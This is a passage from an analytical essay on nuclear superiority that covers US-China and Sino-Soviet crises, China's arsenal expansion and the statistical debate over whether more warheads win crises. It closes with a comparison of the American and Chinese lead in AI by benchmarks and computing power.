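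Johnson also warned that the United States might not know all the targets, and the problem was worse than he knew. The first Chinese bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which had produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. American analysts assumed that the bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for the reactor that would make it. Johnson relied on the same intelligence and thought the Lanzhou plant might never be finished. A raid on Baotou alone that spring or summer would therefore probably not have prevented the October test. In late August the CIA still expected no test before the end of the year.

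On September 15, 1964, Rusk, McNamara, Bundy and John McCone, the director of the CIA, agreed that it was better to let China test than to attack it without provocation. President Johnson approved their recommendation the same day. They left open the possibility of attacking if war with China broke out for other reasons, or of acting jointly with the Soviet Union. Ten days later Bundy raised the subject with Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, who took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested on October 16.

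In 1964 China had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the United States had around 30,000. President Johnson was running for reelection as the peace candidate and wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. More American warheads would not have helped him find the right buildings to strike, make the damage permanent or win Soviet approval. Some officials still considered using force in 1965, when naval intelligence predicted that China would soon have missile submarines. Navy Secretary Nitze and his colleagues proposed sinking the first one on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

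### The Soviet threats of 1969

On March 2, 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed. The two sides fought a larger battle there on March 15. Gerson (2010) concludes in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* that Mao wanted to deter Soviet aggression by showing that China would fight. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had hardly any, but the weapons seem to have had little influence on Mao's decision to attack.

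Soviet leaders responded by proposing border talks and hinting at nuclear war. They made the threats through newspapers and Chinese-language radio broadcasts, then denied making them. In one broadcast, they pointed out that China had no nuclear missiles to match the Soviet rocket forces. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, thought this was an empty show of strength. In April, when the Soviet government proposed a date for talks, the Chinese answered, "please calm down a little and do not get excited."

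The Soviet campaign became more convincing over the summer. In June, bomber units moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practiced attacks on Chinese nuclear plants. On August 13, Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers on the border of Xinjiang, in the far west. Five days later, over lunch in Washington, Boris Davydov, whom Burr (2001) identifies as a KGB officer under diplomatic cover, asked an American official what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Soviet officials asked foreign communist parties similar questions, and on August 27 CIA director Richard Helms told reporters about these questions.

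China began to prepare for war. Its leaders ordered city dwellers to dig air-raid shelters and mobilized the border provinces. In September they agreed to talks, but then began to fear that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. In October Mao and other leaders left Beijing, and on October 18 China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it has done so.

Gerson calls this a rare case of successful nuclear compellence, the use of nuclear threats to make a rival do something. He gives most weight to Helms's remarks, because the American government seemed to be taking the threat seriously. The timing makes that doubtful. China created its air-defense group on August 27, and Beijing is about twelve hours ahead of Washington, so China's leaders can hardly have been reacting to a briefing in Washington the same day. They may have learned of the Soviet inquiries another way. The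 attack of August 13 had also surprised Mao, who until then had thought a large war unlikely. Fears of a conventional invasion and of a nuclear strike both pushed him toward talks, and their effects are hard to separate.

The Soviet Union's gains were also modest. Mao had told Zhou as early as March 22 to prepare for negotiations, so agreeing to them was not a great concession. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023), the two governments reached no conclusive settlement for more than a decade. The Soviet threats also gave Mao a strong reason to seek better relations with the United States, and Chinese diplomats were making tentative approaches by late summer.

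China had little confidence in its own nuclear force. The CIA credited it with fewer than ten medium-range missiles, all liquid-fueled and vulnerable to attack. In November 1968 Mao had told an Australian communist that China was, in a sense, still a non-nuclear power. He relied on the prospect of a long war against an enormous population to deter even a nuclear attack. State Department analysts doubted that the Soviet Union would strike, because it could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, China could rebuild, and the result might be a protracted war. These were American guesses about Soviet thinking, and Kissinger thought the danger was greater than the State Department did. But if the guesses were right, even this primitive force made an attack less attractive, although it was too weak to reassure China's leaders.

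### How few weapons may be enough

After its first test, the Chinese government promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and has repeated the promise ever since. It also says it keeps its forces at the "minimum level required for national security," though it has never specified that level. This policy is usually called minimum deterrence, and its aim is a secure second strike with no more weapons than necessary.

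If an attacker destroys each of n missiles with probability p, and one success or failure doesn't affect another, the chance that at least one missile survives is

1 − pⁿ.

The table shows that chance for two levels of skill on the attacker's part.

| Missiles | Attacker destroys each with 95 percent probability | Attacker destroys each with 99 percent probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 percent | 10 percent |
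| 50 | 92 percent | 39 percent |
| 250 | over 99 percent | 92 percent |

An attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each of a country's 50 missiles should still expect to lose a city, even with ten times as many warheads. Additional warheads would help only if they raised that chance. China kept it down by hiding many of its launchers in tunnels spread across mountain ranges, and Kristensen and colleagues think that even a large nuclear power could not destroy all of them. Secrecy helped too, since an attacker who does not know how many missiles there are cannot calculate the risk. But the formula assumes that each missile's survival is independent of the others', which may be wrong. One intelligence success, such as a map of the tunnels, could expose them all.

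China has not needed to keep its weapons ready for immediate launch. Kristensen and colleagues believe it stores nearly all its warheads away from its missiles, with perhaps 34 mounted in January 2026. Chinese planners expect tension to rise before a nuclear attack, which would give crews time to mount the rest. Storing warheads separately makes an accidental launch less likely in peacetime, but China's ability to retaliate could depend on getting some warning.

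A few surviving weapons might not deter every leader. During the debate over Johnson's studies, George Rathjens, an American arms control official, argued that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than the same loss would hurt China. If so, a small Chinese force would have unusual leverage once it could reach American cities. But those cities were out of range until 1981, and the United States did not attack China before then either. Chinese nuclear weapons therefore cannot be the whole reason for American restraint.

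### The expansion since 2020

In March 2020 China began building 320 missile silos in three fields in its northern deserts, and it has added 30 more elsewhere for larger missiles. Kristensen and colleagues now count 475 launchers for missiles that can reach the continental United States. In 2013 China had about 50 warheads on long-range missiles, and Kristensen and Norris reported that American intelligence expected well over 100 within fifteen years. By 2026 China had about 400.

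It is uncertain how many of the silos hold missiles. The Pentagon says more than 100, but Kristensen and colleagues have found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images. They can match the Pentagon's total of more than 600 warheads only by assigning as many as 160 warheads to the new silos. Corruption has also slowed China down. American intelligence reported in 2024 that some silo lids did not work properly, and crews later covered dozens of silos, apparently to repair them.

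The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It once projected 1,500 by 2035 but has left that figure out of its recent reports. China probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads and would have to produce more to build many beyond that. Even 1,500 would be less than half the American stockpile, so the American officials who call China a nuclear "peer" are premature about warheads, though closer to the truth about ICBM launchers.

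One explanation for the expansion is that China's leaders no longer trust a small force to survive. Missile defense makes a small force even less reliable. Suppose an attacker destroys 95 percent of China's missiles and its defenses stop 80 percent of the rest. Each missile then has a 1 percent chance of arriving. For a force of 50, the defenses reduce the chance that at least one gets through from 92 percent to 39 percent, and China would need about 250 missiles to bring it back to 92 percent. American defenses may be much less effective than this, but a cautious Chinese planner has to consider how they might improve. Kristensen and Norris suggested in 2013 that American missile defenses in the Pacific could lead China to put several warheads on each missile.

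Accurate conventional weapons create a similar problem, because an American president might be more willing to attack Chinese missiles if he could do it without nuclear weapons. The new silo fields lie deeper inside China than nearly all its other ICBM bases, beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. Chinese officials have also said privately that China might respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces, despite its no-first-use promise.

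Fear for the missiles' survival only partly explains the silos. Silos are fixed and visible to satellites, so mobile missiles would seem easier to hide. Silos make more sense if China plans to launch on warning, after its sensors detect an attack but before the warheads land. The Pentagon thinks it does, and the United States and Russia can do the same. Hundreds of silos would also force an attacker to use hundreds of warheads, even if many silos were empty. The silos' visibility may be part of their purpose. In an essay summarized in Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, the analyst Tong Zhao argues that Chinese leaders thought looking weak invited American pressure and wanted to undermine American confidence. Some American officials suspect that China wants to use nuclear threats against its neighbors, above all in a war over Taiwan. The Chinese government has barely acknowledged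 the silos, and Zhao notes that many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know its nuclear strategy, so outsiders cannot be sure how much each motive matters.

These aims require different forces. To deter a nuclear attack, China needs only a few missiles that an enemy can neither find nor intercept. A larger force might help persuade an American president to stay out of a war over Taiwan, though the Soviet Union gained little leverage of that kind from its far greater superiority over China in 1969.

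There is some evidence that the older, smaller force was becoming inadequate even for the first purpose. Milne calculated in 2017 that the United States and China could already do each other extraordinary damage, but that the much larger American force might, under some conditions, have limited the damage to the United States. Chinese and American experts she interviewed agreed that both countries were vulnerable but were unsure whether that would last. China has more than doubled its arsenal since then, which has probably removed much of any American ability to limit the damage, although the United States still has several times as many warheads.

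## What comparisons across many crises show

Political scientists have also compared nuclear crises statistically, to answer questions that no single crisis can settle. Two such studies were published in *International Organization* in January 2013. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) found that states with more nuclear weapons than their opponents were more likely to win crises. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) found that nuclear-armed states were no better than others at making coercive threats succeed. The findings concern different questions, so they could both be true. Later work suggests that Kroenig's result is fragile, but there have been too few nuclear crises to show that superiority makes no difference.

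### The bargaining model

Kroenig starts from a standard model of a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. Neither side wants a war, but each step of escalation makes one more likely, by accident or because leaders lose control. The crisis ends when one side decides the danger is too great and gives way.

Let V be the value of winning, C the cost of a nuclear war, and r the chance of war if a state stands firm. Giving way is worth zero. A state that stands firm gains V with probability 1 − r and loses C with probability r, so standing firm is worthwhile only if

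(1 − r)V − rC > 0, which means r < V/(V + C).

The simpler limit of V/C, used earlier for the Cuban missile crisis, is nearly the same when the harm from a war would far outweigh the value of winning. In Kroenig's theory, superiority lowers C for the state that has it, so the inferior state reaches its limit first and gives way.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Winning is worth 10 to each side, and the stronger side always loses 100 less in a war than the weaker side does.

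| | Stronger side's cost | Its limit | Weaker side's cost | Its limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller losses | 90 | 10% | 190 | 5% |
| Enormous losses | 990 | 1.0% | 1,090 | 0.9% |

The more both sides stand to lose, the more the outcome depends on which of them cares more about winning. When losses are smaller, an advantage of 100 lets the stronger side accept twice as much risk as the weaker one. To match it, the weaker side would have to value winning at about 21 instead of 10. When losses are enormous, the same advantage hardly changes the risk the stronger side can accept, and the weaker side could match it by valuing winning at just over 11.

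This conclusion assumes that superiority reduces a state's losses by a fixed amount. If superiority instead halved those losses, the stronger side could accept about twice the risk of war, however destructive the war was. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee's projections for a Soviet first strike in 1964, about 93 million American and 140 million Soviet deaths, fall between these two cases. If both governments had weighed only deaths and valued winning equally, the United States could have accepted about one and a half times as much risk as the Soviet Union. That advantage would have disappeared if the Soviet government had cared one and a half times as much about the dispute.

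Counting deaths may also be the wrong way to measure C. In a 2019 review of Kroenig's 2018 book (Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25*), the political scientist Charles Glaser argues that Kroenig's estimates leave out the collapse of a society. Once tens of warheads had hit major cities, ports and power systems, a modern economy might be unable to recover. Further explosions would then add little to C, and both sides would suffer roughly the same loss. Glaser says he knows of no unclassified study that fully estimates this damage, so the point at which more warheads stop mattering is uncertain.

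Glaser accepts the model for smaller forces. The difference between one warhead and ten is plainly important, so if the United States could destroy most of a small North Korean force, it should be in a stronger position in a crisis. He disagrees with Kroenig about rivals that can each destroy the other's society. T. Negeen Pegahi, another reviewer, put the objection in terms of the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Kroenig expects the driver of the smaller car to swerve first. Pegahi asks why the driver of the larger car would be more willing to risk a crash that kills them both.

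Even where the model predicts an advantage for the stronger side, that side is not safer, because a state that will accept a 10 percent chance of war may push a crisis further than one that will accept only 5 percent. Glaser cites Robert Powell, a theorist of nuclear bargaining, who showed that reducing American vulnerability could make a nuclear attack on the United States more likely for this reason.

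### Kroenig's twenty crises

Kroenig took his cases from the International Crisis Behavior project's catalogue of crises. He found 20 between 1946 and 2001 in which states on both sides had nuclear weapons. Some involved more than two such states, so the 20 crises produced 26 pairs of opponents. He entered each pair twice, once from each side, which gave 52 observations.

Kroenig counted a state as superior if it had more nuclear warheads than its opponent. The catalogue assigns each participant one of four outcomes: victory, compromise, stalemate or defeat. He counted victory as success and the other three as failure, so a crisis could have two winners or none.

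| | Superior states | Inferior states |
|---|---|---|
| Observations in which the state won | 53% | 15% |
| Crises in which at least one such state won | 55% | 20% |

The percentages are from Kroenig (2013), *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, a post in an online exchange with Sechser and Fuhrmann. They correspond to about 14 wins for the superior side and 4 for the inferior side among the 26 pairs, which makes the superior state about three and a half times as likely to win. The abstract of *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of Kroenig's 2018 book, gives the figure as "over ten times", presumably because that estimate comes from a statistical model that holds other differences between the states constant.

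Kroenig also used such a model in 2013 to estimate how the chance of victory changed with superiority, allowing for conventional strength, the stakes, and whether a state had a secure second strike. The link between superiority and victory remained. Kroenig wrote that he had expected to find no effect and worked out his theory only after seeing the results. That makes it less likely that he went looking for a favorable answer, but it also means that these crises are not an independent test of the theory, since he devised it to explain them.

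The twenty crises involved many of the same states. The Soviet Union took part in 15 of them, India and Pakistan faced each other in four, and the remaining one was between the United States and China. In many of the pairs, the "superior state" is the United States and its opponent is the Soviet Union. The United States was also richer than the Soviet Union and had a stronger navy and wealthier allies, any of which could have helped it win.

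Several of the crises may also have had little to do with nuclear weapons. Glaser would remove five American-Soviet cases because the chance of nuclear war was too small to influence anyone's decisions:

- the 1964 crisis over a Belgian rescue mission in the Congo
- the 1970 dispute over a Soviet submarine base at Cienfuegos in Cuba
- the war in Angola in 1975
- Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983 that alarmed Soviet officials
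- the 1984 dispute over a suspected delivery of Soviet fighters to Nicaragua

If the superior side won a crisis in which nobody thought about nuclear war, its warheads can hardly have been the reason.

Glaser adds that the serious American-Soviet crises all happened before each side could clearly destroy the other, so they cannot show whether superiority matters after that point. This is slightly overstated, because Kroenig's list includes two later crises, the 1973 Middle East war and the 1979 Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But two cases are too few to test the most disputed part of Kroenig's theory.

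### Threats to change the status quo

Sechser and Fuhrmann studied a different set of cases, more than 200 compellent threats that states made between 1918 and 2001. A compellent threat is a demand to change the existing situation, backed by the threat of military force. They found that these threats were no more likely to succeed when the state making them had nuclear weapons, even after they allowed for the possibility that states choose carefully when to threaten.

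Their explanation is that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to this kind of coercion. A threat is more convincing if the state making it could seize what it wants or punish a refusal with little damage to its own interests. Nuclear weapons are bad at capturing territory, and using them would greatly damage the attacker's interests. The weapons may still deter an attack, since a state fighting for its survival has much less to lose by using them.

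States have rarely mentioned nuclear weapons when making compellent threats. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their later book, Sechser and Fuhrmann examine the common view that nuclear weapons give a state an advantage even when it doesn't mention them. They quote the political scientist Robert Art, who describes past nuclear threats as guarded or ambiguous. If the advantage is implicit, the right test is to compare all threats by nuclear-armed states with those by other states, as the 2013 study did.

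The two studies of 2013 differ in four main ways.

| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| States compared | those with more warheads and those with fewer | those with nuclear weapons and those without |
| Opponents | always nuclear-armed | nuclear-armed or not |
| Cases | any crisis, including those in which a state defended the status quo | demands to change the status quo |
| Success | achieving its basic goals | getting the other side to comply |

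A state could therefore gain nothing from nuclear weapons when making demands of a country that has none, yet benefit from having more of them than a nuclear-armed rival. Nuclear weapons could also help a state keep what it has without helping it take more. The American defense of West Berlin would count in Kroenig's favor, but it wouldn't show whether nuclear weapons help a state make new demands.

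Kroenig did not accept this reconciliation because, he argued, the line between deterrence and compellence is often unclear. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, whether Kennedy was defending the status quo or trying to change it depends on whether the status quo means the situation before or after the missiles arrived. Kroenig thought it better to study every serious confrontation than to leave out cases because a researcher had labeled them deterrence.

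In an earlier post in the exchange, Kroenig (2013) also questioned Sechser and Fuhrmann's data. In 10 of 29 versions of their statistical model, states with nuclear weapons were significantly less likely to succeed with a threat. In others, states with weaker conventional forces did better than stronger ones. Kroenig thought results this odd must come from biased data. But the ten versions reuse the same threats, so they are weaker evidence than ten separate tests would be. Kroenig counted seven versions in which relative conventional strength made a significant difference, but a reader who checked the online appendix found only one, out of 69.

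Selection effects might also explain the odd results. A weak state is likely to threaten a strong one only when it has good reason to expect success, but a strong state can risk failure. Strong states may also demand more. Kroenig replied that Sechser and Fuhrmann had ruled out these effects, but another participant doubted that anyone could do so with historical data. The problem affects Kroenig's own study just as much, since leaders decide which crises to enter as well as which threats to make.

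### How fragile the result is

*Survivability not Superiority*, a May 2013 draft paper by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, reanalyzed Kroenig's data. The two observations from each pair of opponents are not independent, because if the United States wins a crisis against the Soviet Union, the Soviet Union has usually failed to win it. Kroenig therefore grouped the observations by pair, but a coding error sorted them into 17 groups instead of 26. Correcting the error increased the uncertainty around his estimate by about 43 percent.

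The usual calculation also underestimates this uncertainty when there are few groups, so Higgins and colleagues applied a stronger correction. The table gives the p-value for each version, which is the probability of finding a link at least as strong as the one in the data if superiority had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

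| Version of the test | p-value |
|---|---|
| As published | 0.003 |
| Correct groups, usual adjustment for few groups | 0.039 |
| Correct groups, stronger adjustment | 0.072 |

The change from 0.039 to 0.072 is fairly small, and a result just above 0.05 does not show that superiority had no effect. The change from 0.003 matters more, because Kroenig's published figure made chance look like a very unlikely explanation and the corrected one does not.

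The result also depends on individual crises. Even with the milder correction, it loses statistical significance if one removes either the Afghanistan case or the dispute over fighters for Nicaragua. The Nicaragua dispute is one of the crises in which Glaser thinks nuclear weapons played no part. Sechser and Fuhrmann had separately objected that comparing the small British and French arsenals with the Soviet one was misleading, because Britain and France were American allies. Kroenig answered that allies do not always act together, as when Eisenhower pressed Britain and France to withdraw in the Suez crisis of 1956. He preferred to drop states with a nuclear-armed protector, and reported that his findings held when he did. But Higgins and colleagues found that, once they had corrected the groups, dropping Britain and France made the result statistically insignificant.

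They then disputed several of the cases. Three, in their view, should not be in the data at all. France had no usable weapons during the Berlin crisis of 1961, Israel probably had none in the Six-Day War of 1967, and the United States barely took part in the Congo crisis. They also thought three outcomes were doubtful:

- Kroenig counted the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969 as a Soviet victory, but Chinese troops stayed on the disputed island, so they called it a stalemate.
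- He counted the Korean crisis of late 1950 as a stalemate. They counted it as a Soviet victory, because the United States failed to defeat North Korea.
- He counted the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 as an American victory. They saw a draw, since it is unclear that China meant to invade and its exercises may have discouraged Taiwan from declaring independence.

These judgments can be disputed too. Soviet leaders did not get everything they wanted in Korea, and the Soviet threats of 1969 did bring China to the negotiating table. But if all three changes are right, the superior side won about 12 of the 26 pairs (46 percent) instead of 14, and the inferior side won 5 (19 percent) instead of 4. The gap is smaller but still considerable, so the disputed outcomes do not explain the whole pattern.

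To see how much confidence in the original data the published result required, Higgins and colleagues created hundreds of simulated versions, each applying a random selection of seven proposed changes. Superiority stopped being statistically significant, even at the looser 0.10 level, when each change had only about a 5 percent chance of being applied. At that rate, about 30 percent of the simulated versions would contain at least one change. But the p-value was 0.072 before any changes, so a small increase was enough to push it past 0.10. The simulation confirms that the result is close to the threshold for significance, but it doesn't show that the link between superiority and victory disappears.

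A deeper problem is that states with more warheads were nearly always stronger in other ways too. Conventional superiority predicted nuclear superiority in every case except the Angola and Afghanistan wars. No democracy in the data had stronger conventional forces but weaker nuclear ones. A statistical model can still estimate the separate effect of nuclear superiority, but only by extrapolating to combinations that never occurred, so the estimate depends on how the researcher sets up the model. When Higgins and colleagues recorded conventional superiority as a yes or no instead of a share of total strength, the p-value for nuclear superiority rose to 0.383.

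A secure second-strike capability was the most consistent predictor of winning in their tests. States that had one were more likely to win in nearly every version of the model. Higgins and colleagues explain this with the same bargaining logic. A state that could lose its whole arsenal to a first strike has much more to fear from escalation than its opponent. Once both can retaliate, extra warheads give neither side much reason to be bolder.

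This reading is plausible and fits Kennedy's concern about the few Soviet missiles that might survive. But the evidence for it comes from the same 26 pairs, and the states with the most secure forces were also powerful in other respects. Higgins and colleagues called the finding tentative. They also reported that plausible values for some effects ranged from almost nothing to an increase of more than 80 percentage points in the chance of winning.

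Kroenig's posts came out before their draft, so they don't respond to it directly. He had already acknowledged the coding error but said it did not affect his results, which was true by the usual standard before the stronger correction. He also defended his work more generally, arguing that the subject is important enough to deserve the best available answer, even if a perfect one is impossible.

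The data are thin, but they can rule out some strong claims. By Kroenig's count, the superior state failed to win in about 12 of the 26 pairs, so superiority does not guarantee success. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the weaker side usually wins. But they cannot separate a moderate benefit of having more warheads from the other benefits of being the United States.

### Which balance to measure

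Kroenig's choice to count warheads strongly affects which country counts as superior. The Soviet Union overtook the United States in total stockpile but never in strategic warheads, so either country could count as superior in the Afghanistan (1979), Able Archer (1983) and Nicaragua (1984) crises, depending on which measure is used.

The problem is different for India and Pakistan, because nobody outside their governments knew how many weapons they had. Higgins and colleagues cite estimates for the early 2000s that run from practically zero to 90 warheads for India and from 24 to 90 for Pakistan. American officials had begun to suspect that Pakistan was ahead in usable weapons. Higgins and colleagues chose not to name a superior side in the crises of 1999 and 2001. With the three American-Soviet cases, that makes five crises out of twenty in which the most important variable depends on a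 definition or a guess.

Warhead counts are also a poor measure of the damage a country would suffer in a war, which is what Kroenig's theory says leaders care about. Pegahi gives the example of a nuclear war in which a country of one billion people would suffer 34 million casualties and a country of 100 million would suffer 33 million. By absolute losses, the small country is slightly better off and should be bolder. But it would lose a third of its population, while the large country would lose about 3 percent. A researcher who measures losses as a share of the population will therefore predict the opposite outcome from one who counts casualties.

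Rachel Whitlark, the third reviewer, points out that warhead totals omit the quality of weapons and how a state plans to use them. Her example is the missiles in Cuba, which brought more Soviet warheads within reach of the United States without adding to the Soviet total. By Kroenig's measure, the balance that Khrushchev was trying to change would have stayed the same.

Leaders also act on what they believe about the nuclear balance, and many American officials were wrong about it during the supposed missile gap. A researcher who uses the true totals may be testing the influence of numbers that nobody knew during the crisis. Whitlark would rather study directly whether leaders thought superiority gave them an advantage, and why.

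### Who starts a crisis and who stays in it

Suh (2023), in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, used new data on strategic nuclear forces and found that having a superior arsenal did not make a state's nuclear-armed opponents less likely to start a crisis. The result held for several measures of the balance. If superiority frightens opponents, it should be especially likely to discourage them at this stage, because governments can observe at least the rough balance before they begin a crisis.

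This makes the result more reliable than one that depends on warhead totals alone. It also fits Cold War history, since the Soviet Union challenged the United States over Berlin and Cuba, and China attacked Soviet border guards, when each was far behind in nuclear weapons. The result does not directly contradict Kroenig, because superiority might help a state win crises without preventing them. But if both findings are right, inferior states have been no more reluctant than others to start crises, although they seldom win them.

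One possible explanation is that a challenger can gain something without winning. Kroenig counts compromise as failure, so he codes Khrushchev's removal of the missiles from Cuba as a failure, even though Khrushchev got a US promise not to invade and the withdrawal of the Jupiters. The International Crisis Behavior catalogue at least separates compromise from defeat. When Higgins and colleagues used its original outcomes and treated compromise and stalemate as intermediate results, the effect of superiority was again not significant.

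Selection can also hide a real effect. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, point out that states weigh their interests against their military strength when deciding whether to enter a crisis and whether to stay in it. A weak state that does not care much about a dispute will avoid it or give in early. The states that remain as a crisis escalates are likely to have a similar combination of strength and commitment.

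The bargaining model shows why. In the earlier example with smaller losses, the weaker side must value winning at about 21 to accept the same 10 percent risk as the stronger side, which values it at 10. If weaker states stay in only when they care this much, the two sides will have equal resolve in every crisis that lasts. A researcher studying those crises would find that superiority made little difference, even though it had kept less committed states out. Suh's study avoids part of this problem by looking at an earlier stage, but it too finds no sign that superiority discouraged challengers.

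The most dangerous disputes may be missing from the record. Glaser suggests that when the stakes are high and conventional forces would probably fight, governments see the danger of nuclear war and avoid the crisis. This would help explain why American and Soviet armies never fought each other directly. It would also mean that the data overrepresent crises that leaders thought they could survive, and so are a poor guide to what nuclear superiority does when war is close.

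Kroenig reports that his findings hold after statistical corrections for selection, and Sechser and Fuhrmann report the same of theirs. Their opposite conclusions therefore cannot be explained simply by one side overlooking selection. Such corrections depend on assumptions about why states enter crises or make threats, however, and much of what matters, such as how strongly a leader cared about the dispute, is hard to measure.

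### Different kinds of nuclear crisis

Bell and Macdonald think part of the disagreement comes from treating all nuclear crises as one kind of event. They classify crises by whether either side has a strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first and by how well leaders can control escalation. A side might have that incentive, for example, because its arsenal might not survive an attack or because it relies on early nuclear use to make up for a weaker army. Leaders can control escalation better when they have firm command of their weapons, know what the other side would not tolerate, keep nuclear forces away from the fighting and can communicate quickly.

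| Type | Incentive to use nuclear weapons first | Leaders' control | What mainly decides the outcome | Value of nuclear superiority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | weak | good | conventional forces | none | China and India at Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | strong | good | conventional forces at first, nuclear forces if it escalates | useful in some crises | India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999 |
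| Brinkmanship | weak | poor | which side will run more risk | none directly | Cuba, 1962 |
| Firestorm | strong | poor | nuclear forces | useful | a possible American-North Korean crisis |

The name of the first type comes from the old idea in nuclear strategy that two states confident of avoiding nuclear war may feel freer to fight on a smaller scale. In the Doklam standoff over a disputed Himalayan border area, India and China both sent troops but neither made nuclear threats. In the Kargil conflict, by contrast, Indian leaders took the possibility of Pakistani nuclear use seriously. India won with conventional forces, but its leaders kept them from crossing the line that divides Kashmir, even though more Indian soldiers died as a result.

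The typology can explain why studies that mix these types of crisis get unstable results. Adding or removing a few crises changes the proportion of each type, which changes the average effect of superiority. Bell and Macdonald expect stability-instability crises to be the most common, since governments can enter them with little risk of nuclear war. An average over all crises would then understate how much superiority matters in a rarer, more dangerous type.

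Bell and Macdonald's argument is more compatible with Kroenig's theory than it first appears. They allow that superiority might affect a brinkmanship crisis by making one side readier to run risks, which is the mechanism in Kroenig's theory. Their classification of the Cuban crisis also depends heavily on Kennedy's judgment. They treat a large imbalance in nuclear forces as one sign of an incentive to strike first, and the United States had a large advantage in 1962. But they call the incentive weak because some Soviet weapons would have survived and Kennedy saw little use in his advantage. Under a president who shared the Joint Chiefs' confidence, the same balance of forces might have produced what Bell and Macdonald call a firestorm crisis.

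Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, go further and object to treating nuclear crises as interchangeable data points at all. They argue that personalities, miscalculation and chance decided the outcomes, and that a count of weapons leaves these out. They reexamine the four crises that Kroenig's book studied in detail: Cuba, the Sino-Soviet conflict, the 1973 war and Kargil. They conclude that the leaders responsible for nuclear decisions found superiority irrelevant at best and sometimes a source of dangerous pressure.

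That is useful evidence against the claim that leaders consciously relied on a larger arsenal. But if each crisis is too unlike the others to support a general law, four of them cannot prove that superiority never matters either. Bell and Macdonald's middle position would be easier to test in principle, because it predicts when superiority should help and when it should not. In practice, dividing twenty crises among four types would leave an average of five per type. Bell and Macdonald also expect the firestorm type, in which a larger arsenal should help most, to be the rarest, and their only example of it is hypothetical.

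## Measuring a lead in AI

In late 2026, American companies have the most capable AI models and most of the computing power to run them. The size of their lead over China depends on the measure. China is roughly three to seven months behind when measured by the public release dates of models of similar quality, and about twenty months behind in computing power. Chinese companies are ahead in models that anyone can download.

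A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their best models but keep secret the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Developers of open-weight models publish theirs, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Most comparisons of models rely on benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks.

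### How far behind the followers are

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

A more recent estimate is shorter. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open-weight model was released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. It was still the best open-weight model 29 days later, on December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

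These gaps are far shorter than the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic tests. They are also harder to date, because no single event like a nuclear test marks a new level of AI capability. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones, whose questions are not published. This is probably because some developers train their models, deliberately or by accident, on material that resembles the public tests. If so, estimates from public benchmarks make followers look closer than they are.

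The two comparisons also differ on when the gap was smallest. *How far behind are open models?* found it smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Raschka puts the gap at 130 days for R1 and 71 days for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that the American company Meta released in 2024.

No American company holds the lead for long. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the ECI when it came out on November 9, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169.

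### Unreleased models

All of these lags are between models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose an American company uses its best model internally for three months before releasing it, while a Chinese company releases its own immediately. A public lag of three months would then be a real lag of six. If instead only the Chinese company delayed its release, the real lag could be zero.

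Companies have reasons to hide how far ahead they are. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, had access to internal data at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Outsiders therefore know which models are on sale but can only guess what companies are running in private, much as American analysts in 1960 had to estimate Soviet missiles they could not see.

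### Computing power and the number of copies

A company can copy a trained model at almost no cost, but each running copy needs chips, memory and electricity. The computing power used to run trained models, called inference compute, is the closest AI equivalent of the bombers and assembly crews that limited how many atomic bombs the United States could have used in 1948.

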